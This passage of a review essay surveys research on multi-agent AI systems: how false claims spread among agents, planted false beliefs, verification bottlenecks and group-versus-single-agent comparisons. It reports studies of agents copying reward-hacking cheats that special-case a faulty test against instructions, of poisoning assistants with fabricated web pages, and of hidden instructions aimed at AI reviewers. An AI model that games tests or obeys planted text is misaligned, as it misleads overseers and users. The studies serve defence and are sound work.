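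Becker and colleagues tested a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage and decided by vote, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points. It did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passage was true. An additional agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy, probably because the others had already stated their answers. The study used three open models. Its passages were selected for being misleading, so ordinary errors would probably do less damage.

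### When a false claim keeps growing

Whether an error spreads through an exchange depends on how many agents read it and how readily they repeat it. According to *A Stochastic ISCS Markov Model for Fake News Propagation* (2026), in the early stage a post read by N agents leads to N × p more posts on average, where p is the probability that each reader repeats the claim.

Suppose 20 agents read each post and 10% of them repeat a false claim. Each post causes two more, those two cause four, and the tenth round of copying produces about 1,000 posts. (The claim still has about an 18% chance of dying out, mostly because none of the first 20 readers may repeat it.) If corrections reduce the share that repeat it to 4%, each post causes only 0.8 more. The expected number of posters, including the first, is then

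1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

Correction only has to bring the share below 5% for the claim to die out. A platform can get the same result by limiting how many agents can read each unchecked post. With only eight readers, the original 10% would also give 0.8.

Real spread is much less even across agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracked messages designed to pass from agent to agent. Among agents that caught one fairly early, 43% passed it to nobody, while the most active fifth caused 62% of the further cases. Each new case eventually led to less than one more on average, because few unaffected agents remained. A false claim can therefore stop spreading because almost every agent has adopted it, so slower spread doesn't prove that a platform's corrections are working.

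Agents can also return to an error after a correction. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) models agents that reject a claim only while they have the evidence against it. Once they lose that evidence, they can adopt the claim again. Correcting an agent once may therefore not be enough if it starts each run without memory.

The claim may also change as it spreads. In a chain of agents in *Mind Viruses*, a message about their dependence on American technology became one about their dependence on a common type of processor and operating system. Some messages lost most of their original meaning but spread just as well as before. A correction aimed at the original wording could easily miss the later versions.

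### Planted false claims

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, planted 540 false claims about invented things, such as products. In each trial, one agent promoted a claim to five honest ones through messages and articles on a simulated web. The honest agents searched that web, talked to each other and kept notes for ten rounds. If they accepted the claim, they also published articles supporting it.

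The ten models accepted between 0% and 9% of the claims when asked about them directly. After ten rounds, the share of honest agents that accepted a claim ranged from about 34% for Claude models in some networks to 96% for Qwen3-32B. GPT-5.5 averaged 50%. Within the Qwen family, the 32-billion-parameter model accepted the claims more often than the 8-billion-parameter one.

Accepting some of these claims was reasonable, because the web contained no evidence against them and new products appear all the time. But the Qwen models also accepted 82% of the claims the researchers classed as impossible. In mathematics, where an agent can often reason about a claim without searching, they still accepted 72%, compared with 98% in commerce.

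The experiment is probably better evidence of how claims spread through shared sources than of how agents persuade each other. Acceptance stayed high even when honest agents never published anything, so the promoter's own messages and articles were apparently enough to spread the claim. In a test with two small models, acceptance changed by less than one percentage point after the promoter left, because its articles and the agents' notes remained. Banning the account that started a false claim would therefore do little to correct agents that had already adopted it.

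Yu and colleagues tested two precautions that applied from the start, and two corrections that began after the promoter had left:

| Countermeasure | Honest agents accepting the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Reminding agents to think independently | 79.7% |
| Labelling the original web pages as official | 83.4% |
| Publishing articles that refute the claim | 57.1% |
| Sending every agent a correction | 27.8% |

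Sending a correction directly to agents worked best, perhaps because they didn't have to find it among the promoter's articles. Every correction in the test was right, but agents might accept a wrong one just as readily, as they did in Li and colleagues' memory experiment when a false claim carried an authoritative label. A platform should therefore check messages sent to every agent more strictly than ordinary posts, because a wrong one could mislead them all.

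### Where the error starts

In Yu and colleagues' study, the shape of the network had little effect on how many agents finally accepted the claims, probably because they could all search the same web. Network shape matters much more when agents learn mainly from their neighbours.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an outdated notice about a data source in teams of agents built with six common software frameworks. In five of the six, the whole team came to rely on it, even in some teams with a reviewer. In two frameworks where a supervisor directs the workers, the error reached every agent when it began with the supervisor, but the infection rate was only 10% and 16% when it began with a worker.

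Their model explains why so few errors died out. In each round, an agent that reads the error adopts it with probability β, and an agent that holds it drops it with probability δ. If every agent has k readers, the error initially grows when

βk > δ

In an uneven network, the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections replaces k, and hubs increase that eigenvalue. For teams that talk in one shared conversation, the best-fitting values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. Agents adopted the error easily and almost never dropped it, so it would grow even if each agent had only one reader.

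These values overstate the danger of an ordinary mistake because Xie and colleagues put the notice in an agent's instructions, which developers train models to follow. When the researchers inserted a false claim as a plain message instead, it usually reached the final result in fewer than one in eight runs.

*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) also found that errors from central agents spread faster and further than errors from agents at the edge of the network, which often stayed contained. But *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (2025) found that networks with a few highly connected agents were among the best at spreading correct information, especially when those agents were capable. So it seems better to check highly connected agents carefully than to remove them.

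Errors can also spread through densely connected networks that have no hub. In one example from *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), four of seven agents began with the right answer to a question about spiders approaching people. After three rounds in a highly connected network, the group had agreed on the wrong answer and become more confident in it.

On Moltbook, a few accounts hold most of the network together. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) linked 39,924 agents by who had commented on whose posts and found a dense core of 343, or 0.9%. Removing a random 20% of agents left a connected group 78% as large as before, but removing the 20% that had commented on the most other agents left one only 15% as large.

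The connections that Sodano and colleagues measured suggest that a moderator could concentrate on a small number of accounts, but the study didn't measure how errors spread. One account had written more than 120,000 comments, and many of the busiest accounts may be spam bots that nobody listens to. Authors on Moltbook rarely returned, even to answer a challenge, so a comment is weak evidence that either the commenter or the author influenced the other.

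Catching errors early also helps. When Xie and colleagues corrected a team at its second step, the team had produced one round of contaminated work on average. By the sixth step it had produced 3.9 rounds, all of which might need revising.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can pick up ways of working from each other as well as facts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied reward hacking, or getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, and set the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Most of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna.

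Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. An agent could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer just for that input. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In most of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, often with a label showing whether each had been accepted.

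| What agents using gpt-5.6-luna saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But the jump to 94% is very large, and it came from agents that rarely cheated when working alone. The AI reviewer recognised 171 of the 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat. A rejected cheat may still help an agent because it shows how to pass the test.

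Telling agents that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted increased cheating by itself. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read only this statement, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given the statement. This also explains how cheating could begin without a planted example. In teams whose instructions included the statement, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work.

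The results varied between models. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when the record held no accepted cheat and 86% of the time when it held one. For gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This resistance doesn't extend to all Claude models, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Copying rates also varied with the cheat. In one experiment, agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents but 11 of 84 written by the experimenter.

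Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

Warnings worked well if they came before a cheat was accepted. When an honest agent warned the team in its chat about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% still copied one that the record labelled as accepted. In another experiment without labels, one warning reduced cheats from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second reduced them to 2. A note in the record next to an honest agent's own code made almost no difference. In the large networks, honest agents' warnings held cheating to 12%, compared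 with 30% without them.

Starting the next task with a fresh agent also reduced cheating. In one continuous conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

These results matter for any group of agents rewarded by a score. On EinsteinArena, for example, a high place on the leaderboard is much like an "accepted" label, and other agents can download the solution. If the solution exploited a fault in the verifier, those agents might learn to exploit it too. Fixing the verifier quickly is necessary, but the audit experiment suggests that some agents would keep copying the method even after the solution lost its place on the leaderboard.

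Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. A platform that publishes its verifier could still run a second, stricter one before updating the leaderboard. Agents should also be able to report a fault before anyone gets credit for using it. Vaid didn't test whether deleting a rejected cheat stops others from copying it. A platform could instead hide the working code and keep a description of the fault, since later agents need to know what has failed.

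The tasks probably make cheating look more common than it would usually be, because a correct program could never pass. On most real tasks, an agent can succeed honestly. The finding is most relevant to very hard or badly specified problems, where cheating may be the only way to get a good score.

### Deliberate manipulation

Someone who wants to mislead agents can exploit the same weaknesses. Yu and colleagues describe a Chinese case from early 2026 in which paid services published many articles online about a smart wristband that didn't exist. Several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice. The services did this by publishing pages the assistants would find, without needing access to the assistants themselves.

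Manipulators can also imitate authority. Xie and colleagues found that false claims that usually failed as plain messages succeeded in most runs when they looked like company policy or an urgent security fix. They propose software that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims already confirmed. It sends contradictions back for correction and either checks uncertain claims or marks them as unverified. The software kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. An exchange could use such a filter on its own posts, but not on what agents read elsewhere.

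Reviewers are an obvious target because one favourable verdict can get a false claim into the record. Authors can hide instructions in papers, and they could also use confident language or signs of authority to influence a reviewer that only reads the text. Torres notes that authors began hiding instructions before journals had established ways to detect them or editorial norms for handling them.

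Simple warnings protect agents from some kinds of manipulation. In *Mind Viruses*, a brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them. But Yu and colleagues' reminder to think independently reduced acceptance of planted claims by only five percentage points, probably because an agent can recognise a suspicious request from its wording, while a false fact can look exactly like a true one. A warning might therefore help a reviewer ignore hidden instructions in a paper, but the reviewer would still have to check the paper's claims. Neither experiment tested reviewers.

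## Does more volume help?

More agents make more attempts at each problem and can do more checking, but they also post more claims that somebody has to sort. The extra attempts help a great deal if a reliable verifier can pick out the right answers. Without one, wrong answers can accumulate much faster than right ones, and what the community learns depends mostly on how much it can check.

### When more attempts pay

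Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 1,000 attempts and more than 99% after 5,000.

This only helps if something can find the right answer among the failures. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out what happens when the verifier makes mistakes. Let t be the probability that it accepts a right answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. It then accepts any given attempt with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the system submits one of the accepted answers at random, that answer is right with probability

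(tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

More attempts bring the second factor close to 1 but don't change tp/s, so the chance of submitting a right answer can't exceed tp/s. The table gives this chance when p is 0.1% and the verifier accepts every right answer.

| Attempts | Verifier accepts no wrong answers | Accepts 1 in 10,000 | Accepts 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
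| 1,000 | 63% | 61% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 9.1% |

With the least reliable verifier, 1,000 attempts produce on average one right answer and ten wrong ones that pass, and 10,000 attempts produce ten right answers and a hundred wrong ones that pass. An exchange that stored everything this verifier accepted would add ten false claims for every true one, however many agents took part. On a problem that agents solve half the time, 99% of the answers the same verifier accepted would be right.

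*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) explains that the more attempts a model needs before an answer passes an imperfect verifier, the more likely that answer is to be wrong. If wrong answers pass 1% of the time and one attempt in ten passes, about 9% of the passing answers are wrong. If only one in fifty passes, about half are wrong, and if only one in a hundred passes, nearly all are. EinsteinArena's database leaves out rejected submissions, so its readers can't make this calculation.

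Problems also differ in difficulty, so extra attempts help less than the first formula suggests. A small Llama model solved competition mathematics problems in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts each would solve 96%. Iyengar found that ten attempts solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. With thousands of attempts, the model found a right answer for 98% of the problems, but the share it got right by majority vote among its answers stayed near 43%.

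Choosing the highest-scoring answer can even make results worse as attempts increase. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains this by comparing the best-scoring right answers with the best-scoring wrong ones. Suppose right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. Right answers usually score higher, but a wrong answer is about 200 times as likely as a right one to score above 5. With enough attempts, the top score almost certainly belongs to a wrong answer.

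### More checks on the same answer

Extra agents can also judge answers. Iyengar compared one judgement with the majority of nine, drawn from eight language models. On competition mathematics, using nine judgements raised the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. The final choice hardly improved, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On graduate science questions, nine judgements raised success by 1.2 points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64. More judges help where their mistakes differ, because many correlated votes carry only as much information as a few independent ones.

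### Groups and single agents with equal budgets

A group usually uses more computation than one agent, so a fair comparison gives both the same amount. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models and six sets of tasks. In one type of group, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In the others, agents debated, reported to a coordinator, or did both.

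| Tasks | Single agent's success | Relative change with groups |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Using a group of agents instead of a single agent changed performance by an average of −0.3%. Groups did well on financial analysis because one agent could read the news while others studied company filings and operations. But the steps in crafting have to be done in order. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the item, while a group assigned agents to unnecessary research and inventory checks.

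Groups rarely gained where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. On the software and command-line tasks, this threshold correctly predicted 94% of the cases, though each case covered only 20 tasks. In the published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues call it a practical rule, not a universal principle.

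In the study, separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. Failed tasks increased far less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, separate agents failed 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for single agents. The largest groups had nine agents, so the experiment provides little evidence about groups of thousands.

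Many groups of agents are also less accurate than a vote among several answers from one model. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that design such groups automatically. A vote among five answers was usually more accurate, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Using a group helped on very hard mathematics with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a team designed by experts did well on a financial task that split neatly into parts.

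Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, found the same pattern in an audit of nine studies. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a group had beaten a single answer from one model, the advantage disappeared once the single model could answer several times. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, likewise found that one agent matched or beat groups given the same number of thinking tokens. They expect groups to catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long text.

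Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that messages can't add information about the answer if every agent starts with the same evidence. Messages can add information if the evidence is divided among the agents. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss and must say whether the number of heads is odd. Two agents who share their results still learn nothing about the answer, but all three together can work it out. Agents may still fail to combine what they know. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence among copies of an open model, their debates did worse than random guessing among the four answer options.

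### AutoScientists

The most encouraging comparison involves long series of experiments. In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), nine agents shared a log of every experiment, a list of dead ends and the best program so far. Three agents proposed experiments and six ran them. Agents criticised proposals on a forum before using computing power on them, and formed new teams when progress stalled.

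One task was to improve a program that trains a small language model. AutoScientists needed 34 experiments to match the level that Autoresearch, a single-agent system, reached after 65. Both systems then started from the same improved program with the same list of dead ends. AutoScientists found seven improvements in 93 experiments, although one only recalibrated the starting score to allow for noise. Autoresearch found none in 100. On 24 biomedical tasks, AutoScientists' average rank was the 74th percentile of human entries, and Autoresearch's was the 66th.

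Gao and colleagues also ran the nine agents without any sharing, the kind of test that EinsteinArena lacks. On the language-model task, the isolated agents achieved almost three-quarters of the full system's improvement. On a task about communication between cells, the score fell from 0.924 with sharing to 0.435 without it. Sharing seems to help on both tasks, but by very different amounts. On a task about how drugs bind to proteins in blood, however, agents that shared a record but couldn't comment scored 0.714, below the 0.784 of agents that shared nothing. Either the results vary a lot between runs, or a shared record can mislead agents when they can't criticize it.

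Gao and colleagues matched the computing used for experiments but not the number of tokens, and AutoScientists used more tokens. The comparison is most relevant where experiments cost much more than thinking about them. Like the other experiments here, this one also had a single owner and a reliable score.

Large numbers of agents can also help by dividing up material. Torres describes a project in which thousands of agents each analysed one part of a whole-brain atlas of genetic experiments. They finished within minutes, and experts who didn't know the source preferred their interpretations to a single agent's. Because each agent had its own part of the data, the result supports dividing the work more than discussing it.

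### When claims arrive faster than anyone can check them

Suppose 10,000 claims arrive each day and the community can check 2,000 well. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models the share of claims that get a real check as capacity divided by arrivals, which is 0.2 here. The other 8,000 must enter unchecked or wait. If they wait, the queue grows by 8,000 a day, and after a month a new claim faces a delay of 120 days.

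Adding unchecked claims to the record raises recall but lowers precision. Suppose 30% of claims are true, 20% of claims are checked, and the check passes 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. A record of only the claims that pass would have 89% precision but 18% recall. Adding the unchecked claims would raise recall to 98% and lower precision to 34%. A platform can keep both groups if it labels them clearly and later agents respect the labels.

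Scarce checking also encourages authors to make their work look good rather than make it correct. In You and colleagues' model, an author divides effort between the two, and appearance matters only when nobody checks the work. Suppose an hour of polishing earns 10 points on an unchecked claim and none on a checked one, while an hour of careful work earns 6 points either way. If the platform checks half of all claims, polishing earns 5 points on average, less than careful work. If it checks only one in five, polishing earns 8 points on average, more than careful work. The same applies to agents if their owners or developers reward them for getting claims accepted.

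Human science already faces a milder version of this problem. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate that researchers produced 24–89% more manuscripts after they adopted language models. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that if output grows by a factor of k and the number of reviewers stays fixed, the checking available per paper falls to 1/k of what it was. An 89% rise in output would cut it almost in half.

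On an exchange, new agents could add checking capacity as fast as they add claims. If checking a claim takes a quarter as long as producing one, agents can keep up by spending 20% of their time on checks. If checking takes as long as producing, they need to spend half. But agents' checks may be less reliable than people's. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 103 teams assessed whether research was reproducible. Teams of people scored 94%, people with AI help 91%, and teams led by AI about 37%. Stronger models may have narrowed this gap, but agents' checks still can't be assumed to be reliable.

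### Remedies and their side effects

The simplest remedy is to check a random sample. Checking 2,000 claims gives the day's error rate to within about two percentage points. It also exposes persistent offenders, since if an account posts ten false claims, the sample has an 89% chance of including at least one. But most false claims stay in the record, and an owner can spread false claims over ten accounts to avoid being caught.

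Ranking claims puts checks where they matter more. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) proposes sending scarce human attention to uncertain, consequential and neglected work. Authors would then have a reason to exaggerate or play down a claim's importance, depending on whether they wanted it checked. A claim that looks minor can also end up supporting many others. A platform could avoid some of these problems by checking a claim when another agent first wants to build on it. It could also check a small random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

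Posting fees reduce the number of claims. *The Verification Bottleneck* argues that editors can recognise quality more easily when work takes effort to produce, and that weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones when it doesn't. A fee could replace some of that barrier. Suppose posting costs $1, acceptance is worth $5 to the owner, and checks pass 60% of good claims and one in fifteen bad ones. A good claim brings in $3 on average and a bad one 33 cents, so only good claims are worth posting. If four in five claims enter unchecked, however, a bad claim brings in about $4 and is still worth posting. The fee also discourages owners with little money, and claims that are unlikely to be good but would matter if they were. A claim with a 10% chance of being good would bring in only 60 cents on average, so its owner would expect to lose money by posting it, even if it would be a major discovery.

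A platform can instead require reviews in return for posts, as MoltJournal does, but agents may write whatever satisfies the rule. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) warns that when AI systems review AI-generated claims without enough expert scrutiny, circulation begins to replace verification. In a test Torres reports, four models reviewed published papers with one planted flaw each and found between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws. Giving credit only for reviews in which the agent reruns code or recomputes a result would help, though it would favor claims that are easy to check this way.

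### Do agents search in different places?

A thousand agents that choose at random among 1,000 equally promising questions will cover about 632 of them. If half the agents choose from the same 50 popular questions and the rest choose from the other 950, the whole group will cover about 439. Some repetition is useful because a second study can confirm the first, but agents with the same habits may repeat the same mistake.

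Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured this tendency in 219,655 research ideas from five models and five agent systems. The average distance in meaning between ideas in the same research area was 0.554, which is 7.5% less than the 0.599 for human papers. Ideas from different models were 0.570 apart, so mixing models closed only about a third of the gap.

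Asking for originality didn't solve the problem. One system told its agents to produce ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before", and its ideas were the most alike, at 0.541. Part of the gap may come from the design, because each idea started from five related papers, and an idea that combines them will tend to lie between them. Ding and colleagues point out that scoring ideas one at a time can't detect such crowding, since a thousand ideas can each look new and still follow a few templates. On alphaXiv's server, at least 13% of the studies were about continual learning.

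Mixing models can help more when a verifier chooses the best result. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) compared single-model and mixed teams of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini models on 11 optimisation tasks. The mixed team was the only one that never scored zero on a task, but excluding one task nearly eliminated its measured advantage. Iyengar found that mixing two models gained 1.6 points on mathematics, compared with the 5 points that independent errors would have given.

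Agents' solutions became more alike when they read each other's in full. In Ann and colleagues' experiment, the average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 after one round. Debate slightly improved single-model teams but made mixed teams worse, while agents that proposed solutions separately kept their advantage. Criticism helped when the fault was easy to find. Mixed teams that debated packed a knapsack within its weight limit in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for single-model teams. On a number puzzle where the fault was hard to find, the mixed teams produced no valid answers in 10 runs, while single-model teams produced six.

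Ann and colleagues suggest sharing scores, descriptions of methods or reasons for failure instead of whole solutions, but they didn't test this. Scores may be a poor choice, since agents in alphaXiv's trials converged on an early leader when they could see the scores. A platform could hide both scores and solutions until agents have submitted a first attempt, and share failures from the start. This would slow agents from building on each other's solutions, as they did to raise the kissing number record, so it seems best suited to the beginning of a search.

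### Would one stronger model be enough?

The equal-budget comparisons support an argument against exchange. Groups gain least where a single agent is already good, and models keep improving. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that one GPT-5 agent with voting beat the most elaborate teams of GPT-4o agents with less than half the tokens. In *WybeCoder* (2026), where a program checks the code exactly, dividing the work among agents helped Gemini 3 but not Claude 4.5 or GPT-5. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) adds a theoretical reason: shared failures limit what extra agents can contribute. An owner with a fixed budget will often gain more from a better model than from more agents.

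This argument is weaker for new knowledge than for benchmarks. Even the best agent usually fails on an unsolved problem, so its success rate is well below the 45% threshold. Its errors may also be harder to catch. Iyengar compared programs written by 17 models on a fixed set of basic tests. Of the wrong programs, 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, the weakest model listed, passed the tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o, probably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler.

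A strong model also makes fewer mistakes, so its accepted answers can still be more reliable on easy problems. If it is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong answers pass the tests, about 3% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it is right 10% of the time on harder problems and the same share of wrong answers passes, about 74% are wrong. A stronger model therefore needs stronger tests, and it can't supply them alone if it overlooks the same cases in the tests as in its answers.

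A proof checker or a laboratory can provide the outside check, so it doesn't have to come from an exchange. Other agents are most useful to a strong model when they have something it lacks, such as different data, access to an instrument or a record of failed experiments.
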